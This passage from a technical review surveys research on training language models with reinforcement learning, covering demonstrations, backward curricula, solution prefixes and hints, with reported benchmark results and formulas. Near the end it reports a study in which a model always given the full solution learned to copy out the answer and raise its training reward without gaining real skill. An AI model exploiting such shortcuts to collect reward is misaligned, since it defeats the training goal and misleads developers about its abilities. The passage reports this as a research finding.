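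The Ministral experiment on its own was inconclusive. Examples raised accuracy by 50 points, but the interval ran from −20 to 94, so the result did not meet the criterion set in advance. The model learned all seven cases that had four examples. Only three types of problem had no examples, and the model learned one of them anyway. Fine-tuning on solutions to other problems had already raised its success rate on that type from zero to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

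The form of the help also mattered. When Ran and colleagues replaced the programs with a sentence stating the formula, accuracy rose by only 6.5 points, and the interval included zero. The fine-tuned models couldn't reproduce the sentence and rarely used its content. Unlike a program, which shows the model what to write for a problem, a sentence requires the model to work out when and how to apply the formula.

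These results are for familiar problem templates with new numbers. On 46 separately written problems, the models trained with examples scored 19.0% and those trained without them scored 15.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Starting from random weights

The models in that experiment had already been trained on a great deal of text, so an example may have drawn on something they had partly learned. In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by training small language agents, with 5 to 50 million parameters, from random weights, so the agents learned only from demonstrations before reinforcement learning. Much larger language models generated the demonstrations, and the researchers kept only the successful ones.

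The experiments used three environments. In Crafter, a survival game, an agent can earn up to 22 achievements. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a request. In Alfworld-Dialogue, the agent does household tasks after asking about details missing from its instructions.

About 1,200 to 2,200 recorded decisions were enough for the agents to start succeeding. On the smallest datasets, they earned a little over three achievements in Crafter and completed 0.8–3.4% of shopping tasks and 3.7–9.7% of household tasks. On the largest, they earned nearly nine achievements, and the best agents completed 58% of shopping tasks and 67% of household tasks. Larger agents weren't always better, as the 10-million-parameter agent beat the 50-million-parameter one by 26 points on household tasks.

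Some agents then surpassed their expert demonstrators through reinforcement learning. In Crafter, a 5-million-parameter agent averaged 14.3 achievements by the end of training, compared with 12 for the expert. Another agent completed 74.4% of household tasks it had never seen, compared with 67.9% for the expert. The WebShop agent remained below its expert's 70%, reaching 50.0% with reward alone and 67.2% when Sorokin and colleagues continued to train it on expert text.

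Reward did little to preserve the agents' language. In a sample of 64 prompts from Crafter, the imitating agent never repeated the marker that introduces an action, but after reinforcement learning it repeated the marker in 72% of responses. Repetition doesn't prevent the agent from acting, so the game's reward doesn't discourage it.

The paper doesn't report reinforcement learning from random weights without demonstrations, so it doesn't measure how much of the result depended on the warm start. But an agent that wrote random tokens would rarely produce a valid action, let alone a useful question.

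### Does reinforcement learning only amplify?

If a model needs some successes before it can learn, reinforcement learning may only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current methods do only this. They compared models before and after training on tasks with checkable answers, using pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

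The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

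For example, suppose a base model solves each problem in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves four fifths of the problems in 90% of attempts and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 72%, but its pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 80%.

Lucky guesses could also explain high scores at large k. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the base models could solve. They found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems from a school mathematics set and 5 of 6 from AIME. Results on programming tasks, where guessing is very unlikely to pass every test, followed the same pattern.

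The base model also gave high probability to the solutions of the model trained with reinforcement learning, but this check covered only two problems. However, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every k, which suggests that demonstrations can add something that reward did not.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports both sides. It examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved each of the 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts. However, 2,000 more steps of training raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the scorer was lenient about format.

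These experiments show that reinforcement learning often concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already find, and sometimes makes the model lose others. They don't rule out other effects, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the result.

### Longer training

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tested longer training on a puzzle where they could check every step. Each rule in the puzzle replaces a short string with one letter, such as *ae* with *c* or *bc* with *a*. The model has to reduce a long string to a single letter in at most 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time takes too many tokens, so the model needs shortcuts, such as turning *bae* directly into *a*.

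Pretraining included only single rules. In 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. Shortcuts that combined successive rules became more common than single rules only after about 12,500 iterations, so a short run would have ended before most of the change.

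Repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts worked faster at first but soon levelled off. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference with a formula. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and a feature such as an invalid shortcut appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. The GRPO update to that feature has the same sign as

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

If an invalid shortcut appears in one of two successes and five of six failures, its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.50 − 0.83 = −0.33, so GRPO discourages it. Fine-tuning on the successes discards the failures and trains the model to copy the shortcut along with everything else in the successful responses.

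The model also had easier problems to learn from, since in 60% of the training problems the solution fitted within the limit without shortcuts. This probably explains why longer training worked here but not in Ran and colleagues' experiment, where the model practised the hardest problems and never earned a reward on most of them.

### Combining known skills

Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning can build new abilities out of old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model individual functions but not how to apply one to the result of another. The model then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning, and the skill carried over to new settings. In a similar test on a small Llama model, *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that teaching separate skills first and then using reinforcement learning gave 36.9%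 accuracy on unfamiliar combinations, compared with 10.5% for direct fine-tuning on combined examples.

But *Select and Improve* (2026) got a different result with chains of calculations. After fine-tuning on two-part chains, reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five parts. Without any examples of chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could do each part.

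Practising skills separately isn't a reliable substitute for practising the combination. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned individual mathematical skills through reinforcement learning but usually couldn't combine them. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that success rates on new combinations in programming rose from almost zero to 60–70%, and suggests that joining pieces of a program is easier than inventing a new line of reasoning. In both papers, success rates stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different kind of solution.

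Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile these findings by measuring two things before training: how often the model produces a complete solution, and whether it can carry out each step separately. If it already produces complete solutions and can do the steps, reward should amplify those solutions. If it can do only the steps, the difficulty is combining them. If it can't do the steps either, it needs to learn them first.

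Qu tested this on strings of five digits with two operations. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any tens. Starting from 12345, F gives 23451, and G then gives 53451. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and the model earned reward only if every step was right. The table shows success per attempt before and after reinforcement learning:

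| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

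In the third row, all three models could carry out F and G almost perfectly, yet none solved any test problems in 64 attempts. The two Qwen models learned nothing from reinforcement learning. Gemma did learn, and Qu later found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. A model can therefore fail every test problem and still succeed just often enough to learn.

Reward improved success over many attempts as well as on the first. For Qwen2.5-1.5B in the last row, pass@64 rose from 53.3% to 97.1%, the opposite of the fall Yue and colleagues observed. The two results are compatible because pass@k at large k can rise only if the base model still fails on many problems at that k.

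Part of the dispute is about what counts as an existing ability. A language model gives almost every text a nonzero probability, so in a loose sense it can already write any solution, and no finite number of failed attempts can prove otherwise. If an ability means solving a problem within 64 or 1,024 attempts, experiments by Abdulsalam and colleagues and by Qu show that reinforcement learning can add abilities. They don't show that it can do so without any successes to learn from, and both mainly use small models and artificial tasks.

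Qu's second measurement is harder to interpret. Models that had learned F alone and then seen 300 combinations could sometimes use G within a complete solution but almost always failed when asked to apply it by itself. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show whether testing skills separately predicts anything that the rate of complete solutions doesn't.

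## How can practice begin partway through a demonstration?

A developer can also use demonstrations to shorten the task, without first fine-tuning the model on them. The model receives the opening of a successful example, writes the rest, and earns the usual reward if the result is correct. At first it starts near the end, where it has few chances to make a mistake. As it improves, the developer moves the starting point earlier until the model writes everything. Researchers call this a backward or reverse curriculum.

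In the earlier task of ten decisions with five options each, a learner that guesses from the beginning needs about 9.8 million attempts on average. If a demonstration supplies the first nine decisions, the learner has to guess only the tenth, which takes five attempts on average. If one success is enough to learn that decision for good, the demonstration can then supply only the first eight, and the learner again needs about five attempts because it already knows the last step. Working back to the first decision this way takes ten stages, or about 50 attempts in total.

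One success rarely teaches a step perfectly. If the learner gets each practised step right with probability q, stage k succeeds with probability 0.2 × q^(k−1). The table gives the expected number of attempts needed to see one success at every stage:

| Reliability of practised steps (q) | Attempts over ten stages |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50 |
| 95% | 64 |
| 80% | 166 |
| 50% | 5,115 |
| 20% (no learning) | 12.2 million |

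If each stage takes 100 successes to learn instead of one, these numbers grow a hundredfold, but at 95% reliability the total is only about 6,400. The last row shows that the saving comes from learning each stage before moving on. Longer tasks also need more reliable steps, because with 100 decisions and 95% reliability per step, the learner would complete the 99 practised steps less than 1% of the time.

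### From a video game to text

*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) applied this method to an Atari game known for its sparse rewards. To reach the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

Salimans and Chen recorded one successful game and first started their agent a single jump away from the key. They moved the starting point earlier in the recording whenever at least 20% of attempts matched or beat the recorded score from that point on. The agent never trained on the recorded actions. It eventually scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 for the demonstration and 41,098 for the best earlier result they list. It picked up extra diamonds and used a key that Salimans and Chen hadn't known would reappear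 after a while.

Another experiment tested how the method scales on a simple problem in which an agent walks along a cliff of N states. One of two actions moves the agent forward, the other makes it fall, and it gets a reward only at the far end. When episodes started at the beginning of the cliff, training time grew exponentially with N. With the backward curriculum, it grew with the square of N, because there are N stages and each takes on the order of N steps.

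Others had already restarted Atari games from recorded states, but without gradually moving the starting point from the end of the demonstration to the beginning. Salimans and Chen found this gradual shift vital for getting any benefit from the demonstration. On difficult games, the schedule also had to respond to the agent's success instead of being fixed in advance.

An agent that starts earlier in the game rarely reaches the exact state in the recording, so it has to apply what it learned from that state to similar ones. This worked in Montezuma's Revenge but much less well in Gravitar and Pitfall. The trained agent was also fragile. When the game randomly repeated a quarter of the agent's actions, the average score fell to 10,000.

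Restarting a game partway through requires software that can save and restore the game's state. For text, the developer only has to paste the first part of the demonstration after the prompt, though tasks that use outside tools may require more. But when the model starts from the prompt alone, it almost never writes the demonstration's opening word for word, so, like a game-playing agent, it has to apply what it learned to openings of its own.

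MIXER, a 2015 method, worked backwards by letting a model write a growing final part of each text, but it also trained the model to imitate the opening. In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the opening only as a starting point. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on worked solutions to eight sets of reasoning problems, then cut each solution at five or six places and trained the model to continue from those points. Average accuracy was 61.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 62.8% when the starting points moved strictly backward, from the end of each solution towards the beginning.

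Performance dropped sharply each time the strict version moved to a new stage. When Xi and colleagues mixed all the starting points throughout training, average accuracy rose to 65.6%. Removing the starting points furthest from the answer hurt performance most, while removing the easiest ones had little effect. The model evidently needs practice with long continuations as well as help with short ones.

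### When copying and searching both fail

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task on which imitation and reinforcement learning both fail but a prefix helps. The model receives 16 bits and writes 16 pairs of bits. The first bit in each pair can be anything, but the second must be the parity of that free bit, the matching input bit and the previous pair's parity bit, so it is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1. A random answer in the right format has a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of succeeding.

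Amani and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on 1,024 examples. Fine-tuning taught it the format but not the rule, and during the reinforcement learning that followed, its reward stayed at 0.1, the amount for a correctly formatted answer. Their method, AdaBack, solved the task in under 700 training iterations. It sets the prefix length separately for each example, revealing less after the model does well and more after it does badly. Xi and colleagues' method, which doesn't adapt the length this way, reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

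Each recorded answer contains only one value for the last free bit, but a model that starts practicing just before that bit can try both values with everything else unchanged. It can then learn from the reward that when the free bit changes, the parity bit must change too. This makes the rest of the rule easier to learn.

AdaBack also improved several base models on mathematics problems. But it did not help models already trained to follow instructions, or models whose pretraining had included most of the problem types.

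### UFT: shorten the hint and also imitate it

*UFT* (unified fine-tuning; Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2025) combines prefixes with imitation. The model receives the problem followed by up to the first five sentences of a solution. The number of sentences is random, but its average falls smoothly from 95% of the maximum to 5% over the first 300 training steps. For the last 200 steps, the model receives none of the solution.

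Reward trains the part the model writes. A second term raises the probability of the hint itself, so the objective for a hint of l tokens is roughly

expected reward − β × (divergence from the original model) + β × Σ log π(hint token | text before it)

where the sum covers the l hint tokens and β is a small weight, 0.001 in the experiments. With no hint, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. With the whole solution as the hint, only imitation remains.

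The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over nine test sets, for models trained on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics or logic puzzles. The third column is Liu and colleagues' run of the method from Xi and colleagues:

| Model | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Mixed starting points | UFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.25 | 7.28 | 7.36 | 9.45 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.08 | 11.70 | 18.65 | 22.23 |
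| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.15 | 17.34 | 28.02 | 30.93 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 3.29 | 2.20 | 3.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.01 | 4.79 | 5.03 | 3.72 |

UFT has the highest average in three of the five rows. On the largest Qwen model, which could find many answers unaided, ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly better. On Llama-3.2-3B, both of the other methods that used solutions beat UFT. When Liu and colleagues kept the shrinking hint but removed the imitation term, small models did worse than they did with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Those models apparently needed to learn some of the solution's content as well as start partway through it.

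### What UFT's theorem proves

Liu and colleagues also proved that hints can reduce the number of attempts from exponential to polynomial in the length of a solution. They describe a problem as a tree with B choices at each of H steps. The measure is how many complete attempts a learner needs before it succeeds at least half the time:

- Without hints, every algorithm needs at least B^H / 4 attempts on some problem.
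- With hints, a version of UFT needs at most on the order of B × H⁵ × (log B)² / Δ² attempts, where Δ is the gap between the best reward and the next best.

The second result makes several assumptions:

- The hints come from a known path that earns the highest reward.
- The policy has separate adjustable numbers for every point in the tree, whereas a language model shares its parameters.
- Hint lengths are uniformly random throughout training, so some attempts always start at the beginning.
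- At each point an attempt visits, the algorithm tries every possible next choice and follows each to the end.
- The weight β is small, and the algorithm tests all its intermediate policies and returns the best.

The full formula for the polynomial allows about 250 billion attempts at a ten-step task with five choices per step, a reward of 0 or 1 and a learner that starts by guessing uniformly. That is far more than the 9.8 million attempts that guessing takes. The formula gives a number below the lower bound only for tasks of about 19 steps or more. It is a worst-case guarantee, so the algorithm may need far fewer attempts in practice.

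The theorem also compares a learner that has the solution with one that doesn't. For a single problem with a known answer, memorising the answer would need no search. The theorem therefore shows how much a demonstration helps, but it doesn't show that starting from a prefix uses the demonstration better than imitation does. It also doesn't cover new problems, where memorising wouldn't help.

### POPE: one short prefix that never changes

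Qu and colleagues turned to prefixes after entropy bonuses and easier problems failed to help Qwen3-4B-Instruct with problems it never solved in 128 attempts. Their method, POPE (privileged on-policy exploration), takes these prefixes from solutions written by people.

For each problem, the method tries a few evenly spaced prefixes of the solution and keeps the shortest one from which the base model succeeds at least once. If none works, it uses a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. A guided prompt contains the problem, the prefix, and an instruction to study the partial solution and complete it. Half the hard training prompts are guided, and the other half contain only the original problem. Each problem's prefix stays the same throughout training, and the model never trains on the prefix tokens.

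The table shows unaided success, in percent, after training. The hard set consists of the 256 training problems themselves, and HMMT is a mathematics competition usually considered harder than AIME:

| Training | Hard set, 1 attempt | Hard set, 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.57 | 7.42 | 29.06 |
| Hard problems | 13.55 | 32.89 | 31.04 |
| Hard problems with POPE | 15.50 | 42.53 | 37.81 |
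| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.24 | 25.12 | 37.03 |
| The same mixture with POPE | 13.98 | 36.42 | 40.45 |
| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.00 | 12.37 | 24.50 |
| Fine-tuning on prefixes with the model's own correct endings | 5.14 | 24.50 | 30.08 |

On hard problems alone, POPE raised the success rate of a single attempt by only two points but raised success within 16 attempts by almost ten. POPE made the largest difference when easy problems would otherwise have crowded out the hard ones.

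Fine-tuning on the human solutions made the model worse at HMMT, and reinforcement learning afterwards solved virtually no more hard problems than reinforcement learning from the base model. This looks like the opposite of Ran and colleagues' result, in which a few examples made later reinforcement learning possible. A likely reason is that Ran and colleagues used programs the base model had written, while Qu and colleagues used solutions written by people, whose style of reasoning differs from the model's. Fine-tuning did less damage when the model had written the endings, which fits this explanation.

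### PrefixRL: the model's own rare successes

A model can also generate the prefix. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for long reasoning had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. They then kept sampling until the model produced one correct solution to each problem. This search takes a lot of compute, but the developer has to run it only once and can sometimes reuse solutions from earlier training runs.

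Setlur and colleagues' method, PrefixRL, cuts each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. The model practises on the three resulting prompts and on the original problem. As in POPE, the cuts stay fixed and the model isn't trained on the prefix tokens. They found that the chance of success often stayed near zero as the prefix grew, then jumped once the prefix contained the key idea, such as a particular theorem.

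The strongest baseline fine-tuned the model on the same solutions before reinforcement learning. With the same total compute, including the initial search for solutions, PrefixRL's accuracy on the original training problems was more than 45 points higher for Llama and 30 points higher for Qwen3-4B. PrefixRL reached the baseline's reward with about half the compute. It also beat the baselines by more than 10 points on three sets of competition problems kept out of training. When Setlur and colleagues took the prefixes for Llama from Qwen's solutions instead, the results were about as good.

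They also asked whether practising on altered problems could change which policy is best. The training objective adds the reward on prefixed problems to the reward on the original ones. Suppose every prefix comes from a correct solution and the model can represent a policy that writes all of these solutions. That policy gets the maximum reward on both sets of problems, so any policy that maximises the sum must also get the maximum reward on the original problems. This is the property Christiano wanted from side information. The proof doesn't apply if the model can't solve all the problems at once, because it may then do better on prefixed problems by doing worse on the original ones.

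### Why practice after a prefix helps without one

In Salimans and Chen's cliff problem, the agent learns each state separately, so it can't succeed from the beginning until the starting point has moved back to the beginning. POPE never moves its starting point, so the model must transfer what it learns after the prefix to attempts without a prefix.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose an unaided attempt reaches a useful idea 5% of the time and turns it into a correct answer in 1% of those cases, for an overall success rate of 0.05%. If practice after the prefix raises that 1% to 60%, the overall rate becomes 3%, even though the model reaches the idea no more often. The share of groups of eight attempts with at least one success rises from 0.4% to about 22%, and reward can then make the model reach the idea more often. Qu and colleagues call this stitching.

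But stitching alone isn't enough if the model almost never reaches anything like the human prefix. Qu and colleagues argue that two of the model's behaviors help. It follows instructions, so it can build on a prefix it would never have written. It also often goes back over earlier steps while reasoning, so its guided attempts pass through points close to the start of the problem, which an unaided attempt could plausibly reach.

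They tested the second part by changing the instruction to tell the model to continue from the prefix without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it. The model trained with the new instruction solved more problems with the prefix but fewer without it. In one problem they examined closely, the model trained with the original instruction reused several ideas from the guided solutions when it worked without the prefix, while the other model mostly used a different approach.

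This is good evidence that going back over the prefix matters. It could also matter more directly, because reward reinforces the model's restatement of the opening in its own words, even though the model receives no training on the prefix tokens themselves. Forbidding restatement removes that training. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from Qu and colleagues'. It also didn't vary how well the model follows instructions, so the evidence for that half of their account is weaker.

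Setlur and colleagues ruled out another possible explanation by training only on prefixed problems. Accuracy on the original problems still rose, an effect they call back-generalization. It appeared sooner when the training included fairly short prefixes. With only very long prefixes, it took many more steps, though accuracy had improved somewhat after 800.

They think stitching can't fully explain this, because the model's approach to the two kinds of prompt changed together. On one problem, most prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the untrained model used it in about 90% of its continuations. During training, the model used it less and adopted Dirichlet's theorem, which had appeared in under 2% of continuations. The same change appeared in its unaided attempts, although it had never trained on them. Both kinds of attempt depend on the same parameters, so an update for one also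 changes the other.

The prefix also seems to help more when it is related to the task. In another experiment, Setlur and colleagues put a different problem and its solution before the one to solve. When the two problems shared a strategy, training raised success within four attempts to 63% on the problem being practised and 60% on the one in the prefix. Training on the practised problem alone raised it to only 18%. An unrelated problem in the prefix brought no such gain. These detailed tests used only a handful of problems, so they show that the effect can happen but not how often.

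When prefixes are gradually shortened during training, convergence between accuracy with and without a prefix is weaker evidence of transfer. The two accuracies would converge even if the model learned nothing, because the tasks become the same as the prefix disappears. *MOER* (2026), which shortens its prefixes in this way, reports such convergence and interprets it as the model absorbing the skill. A rise in unaided accuracy, compared with a model trained without prefixes, is a better test.

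### How much should the prefix reveal?

A longer prefix makes success more likely but leaves the model less to practise. *Max Out GRPO Signal* adjusts the prefix length during training to keep the average success rate near 50%, where GRPO learns most. According to the paper, a fixed prefix soon makes problems too easy as the model improves, and groups then contain only successes. The method gives harder problems slightly longer prefixes and phases out all prefixes over roughly the last fifth of training.

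With the same training compute, this gave 2.1 times the accuracy of ordinary GRPO on unseen hard problems for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 1.6 times for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The comparison excludes the compute used beforehand to measure each problem's difficulty. The method also beat prefixes of fixed length, whereas Qu and colleagues found that POPE didn't need to vary the prefix length. They suggest that a model can make up for a fixed starting point if it writes long, self-correcting solutions, but not if it writes short answers.

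A 50% success rate isn't always the right target, though. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes Adaptive Reference Guidance (ARG), which trains the model on the complete text, including the prefix. A long prefix then has another drawback, because much of the training text is unlike anything the model would write.

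When all eight of the model's attempts at a problem fail, ARG has it make eight more, starting from prefixes of the demonstration of various lengths. Correct new attempts replace some of the failed ones. If none is correct, the demonstration itself replaces one of the failed attempts.

Ideally, the model would learn from its own correct solutions. Wang and colleagues therefore measure how far the training text is from that ideal, using the KL divergence. For one continuation, with the demonstration as a fallback, it equals

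log(p / π(r)) − d × S + (1 − d) × log(1 − d)

Here p is the model's unaided chance of success, and π(r) is the probability it assigns to the demonstration r. d is the chance that it completes the prefix correctly but differently from the demonstration. S is the surprisal of the part left out, which is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for that part given the prefix.

The first term is the distance if the model trains on the demonstration alone, and the prefix doesn't affect it. The last term always lies between −0.37 and 0. A developer should therefore choose a prefix that makes d × S large. If the problem is hard and there is no prefix, d is close to zero, while S is close to zero if the prefix contains nearly the whole solution. The best length is somewhere in between, and it can be shorter than the length at which the model succeeds most often.

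This happened in a training run with Qwen3-8B. Near the end, prefixes that left about a quarter of the demonstration's surprisal unrevealed succeeded 43.8% of the time, while those that left about half succeeded 23.7% of the time. When Wang and colleagues multiplied each success by the fraction of surprisal left, the averages were 0.080 and 0.099, so the shorter prefixes scored higher. ARG uses the results of its own attempts, across all problems at once, to learn how much of the demonstration to reveal, and it gradually moved towards revealing less.

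Wang and colleagues tested ARG on five competition sets of 30 problems each, allowing 12 attempts per problem. With Qwen3-4B, ARG solved 67.3% of the problems, compared with 64.0% for GRPO and 66.7% for BREAD, another method that uses prefixes. With Qwen3-8B, ARG solved 70.0%, GRPO 62.7% and BREAD 67.3%.

ARG leads BREAD by one problem out of 150 for the smaller model and four for the larger. Removing the surprisal weight, so that ARG favored whatever succeeded most often, lowered the scores by four and six points, which supports the theory. But differences of this size may be partly noise. When Wang and colleagues gave the smaller model eight extra unaided attempts after each failed group, it solved 60.0% of the test problems, four points less than with ordinary GRPO, even though extra attempts should hardly make training worse.

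## How else can hints and demonstrations be used during reinforcement learning?

A prefix gives the model the start of a solution to continue. A developer can also turn the solution into advice and add it to the prompt, train the model on the solution's tokens alongside its own attempts, or have a teacher score each token the model writes.

### Hints the model writes for itself

In SAGE, the method that Liao and colleagues propose, the model writes its own hints. It works from a reference solution, which it sees only while writing them. For each problem, training proceeds as follows:

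1. The model makes a group of attempts without help, usually eight. If any of them succeeds, the group goes into an ordinary GRPO update.
2. If all of them fail, the model reads the reference solution and writes a brief hint that doesn't give away the answer.
3. The model makes a new group of attempts with the hint in its prompt. If these fail too, it moves on to a more detailed hint, and then to a third.
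4. GRPO compares the attempts in the final group, which all share one hint, and updates the model.

One problem is to find the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97, with both numbers written in base b. The first hint is to rewrite both numbers in terms of b, and the second is to combine them so that b cancels. The third gives the two expressions, b + 7 and 9b + 7, and the step of subtracting nine times the first from the second. The result is −56, so b + 7 must divide 56. This gives b = 21 or 49, which sum to 70.

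The reward stays the same, and the update follows the sum over attempts of

A × ∇ log π(y | x, h)

where h is the hint. The model wrote y after reading h, so h belongs in the formula. When Liao and colleagues left it out, the average test score fell from 59.2% to 56.5%. A likely reason is that the model would hardly ever write some of these texts without the hint, so the update no longer matches the way the attempts arose.

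The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six sets of mathematics problems, without hints:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | SAGE-Light | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8 | 21.9 | 23.0 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8 | 41.1 | 41.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.8 | 68.7 | 68.9 | 70.0 |

SAGE helped Llama, the weakest model, most. Llama never solved 40.2% of the training problems with GRPO, compared with 30.0% with SAGE. All methods trained for the same number of steps, but SAGE took 2.3 times as long as GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, so the extra attempts may explain part of its lead. SAGE-Light, which chooses each hint from the previous epoch's success rate, took 1.2 times as long as GRPO but gained less than SAGE.

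The model being trained can write its own hints instead of getting them from a stronger model. Liao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on 4,500 problems for which no attempt had been correct. After 200 steps, the average test score had risen from 53.3% to 54.1% without hints, and to between 54.9% and 57.1% with them. Hints that the model kept rewriting during training did about as well as hints from GPT-5, or slightly better.

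*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a separate model to write hints based on the problem, a failed attempt and the reference solution. This model is rewarded for hints that produce a learning signal and whose benefit carries over to attempts without them, and penalized for leaking the answer.

### When the model relies on the hint

Gains from training with a hint don't automatically carry over to problems without one. The training changes the probability of an answer given both the problem and the hint, but users will supply only the problem.

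In *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a pilot study on mathematics in several languages that shows the danger of never removing hints. They gave Qwen2.5-7B part of a worked solution with every training problem. The model earned more reward during training than one trained with ordinary GRPO, but did worse on test problems without hints. Its answers also grew longer, largely because it repeated itself.

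Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) found in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* that a model that always saw the full solution soon learned to copy out the answer in a few tokens. Its training reward rose quickly, but it did worse without hints than a model that got help only after failing.

POPE also keeps its hints throughout training, apparently without this harm. But its prefixes usually contain only part of a solution, and half of its hard training prompts have no prefix.

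### Hints that fade

SAGE withdraws hints automatically, because it uses them only when a whole group fails. Other methods follow a schedule. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes one for a model with trillions of parameters. The model sees the opening of a recorded line of reasoning, and the fraction it sees at training iteration t is

p₀ × e^(−γ × t × s)

where p₀ is the starting fraction, γ sets the speed of the fading, and s is the model's success rate on that problem before reinforcement learning, measured over several attempts. With p₀ = 0.5 and γ = 0.01, the hints would fade like this:

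| Initial success rate s | Revealed at t = 0 | t = 200 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 10% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 50% | 41% | 18% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The problems that most need a hint therefore keep it throughout training. The report says that hints shrink as the model improves, but s is measured before training, so the formula doesn't reflect later improvement. Updating s during training would fix this. The report's detailed analyses cover other design choices, so they don't show how much the hints contributed.

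Fan and colleagues reveal a fraction ½(1 + cos(πt/T)) of the worked solution at step t. The hint starts as the whole solution and shrinks, slowly at first, to nothing by step T. They sort languages into three groups by how much training text exists in each. At every step, they calculate the share of a group's problems on which at least one attempt has a positive advantage. Once a running average of this share passes a threshold, they stop giving hints for that group early.

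This rule does respond to training, but it measures attempts made with hints, so a high share doesn't show that the model can succeed without them.

An answer earned reward only if it was correct, in the right format and in the language of the question. For Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO that also rewarded the right language produced correct answers in that language an average of 26.3% of the time on one benchmark and 13.9% on another. Training with fading hints raised these averages to 28.6% and 15.6%. Keeping the full hints throughout training lowered performance.

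### Learning the answer without the hint

Phan and colleagues use hints only to produce good answers, then train the model to write those answers from the original prompt. They divide each reference solution into N pieces and train for N + 1 epochs, the first without hints. In each later epoch, their method, RGPO, does the following:

1. The model makes unaided attempts at each problem, and these go into an ordinary reinforcement learning update.
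2. If the problem currently has a hint, the model makes further attempts with it. The prompt also contains one of its earlier answers and that answer's score.
3. RGPO keeps a guided answer only if it scores higher than every unaided attempt in the same round.
4. A second term in the update raises the probability of the answers it kept, given the original prompt alone.
5. If every unaided attempt failed, the next epoch reveals one more piece of the solution. If any succeeded, it reveals one piece fewer.

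With ỹ for an accepted answer, the additional part of the update is

λ × the average of ∇ log π(ỹ | x)

This formula omits h, which looks like the mismatch that hurt SAGE. But RGPO avoids two likely causes of trouble. It copies only guided answers that succeeded, whereas a policy-gradient update also makes failed answers less likely. In addition, λ was at most 0.01 in the experiments with language models.

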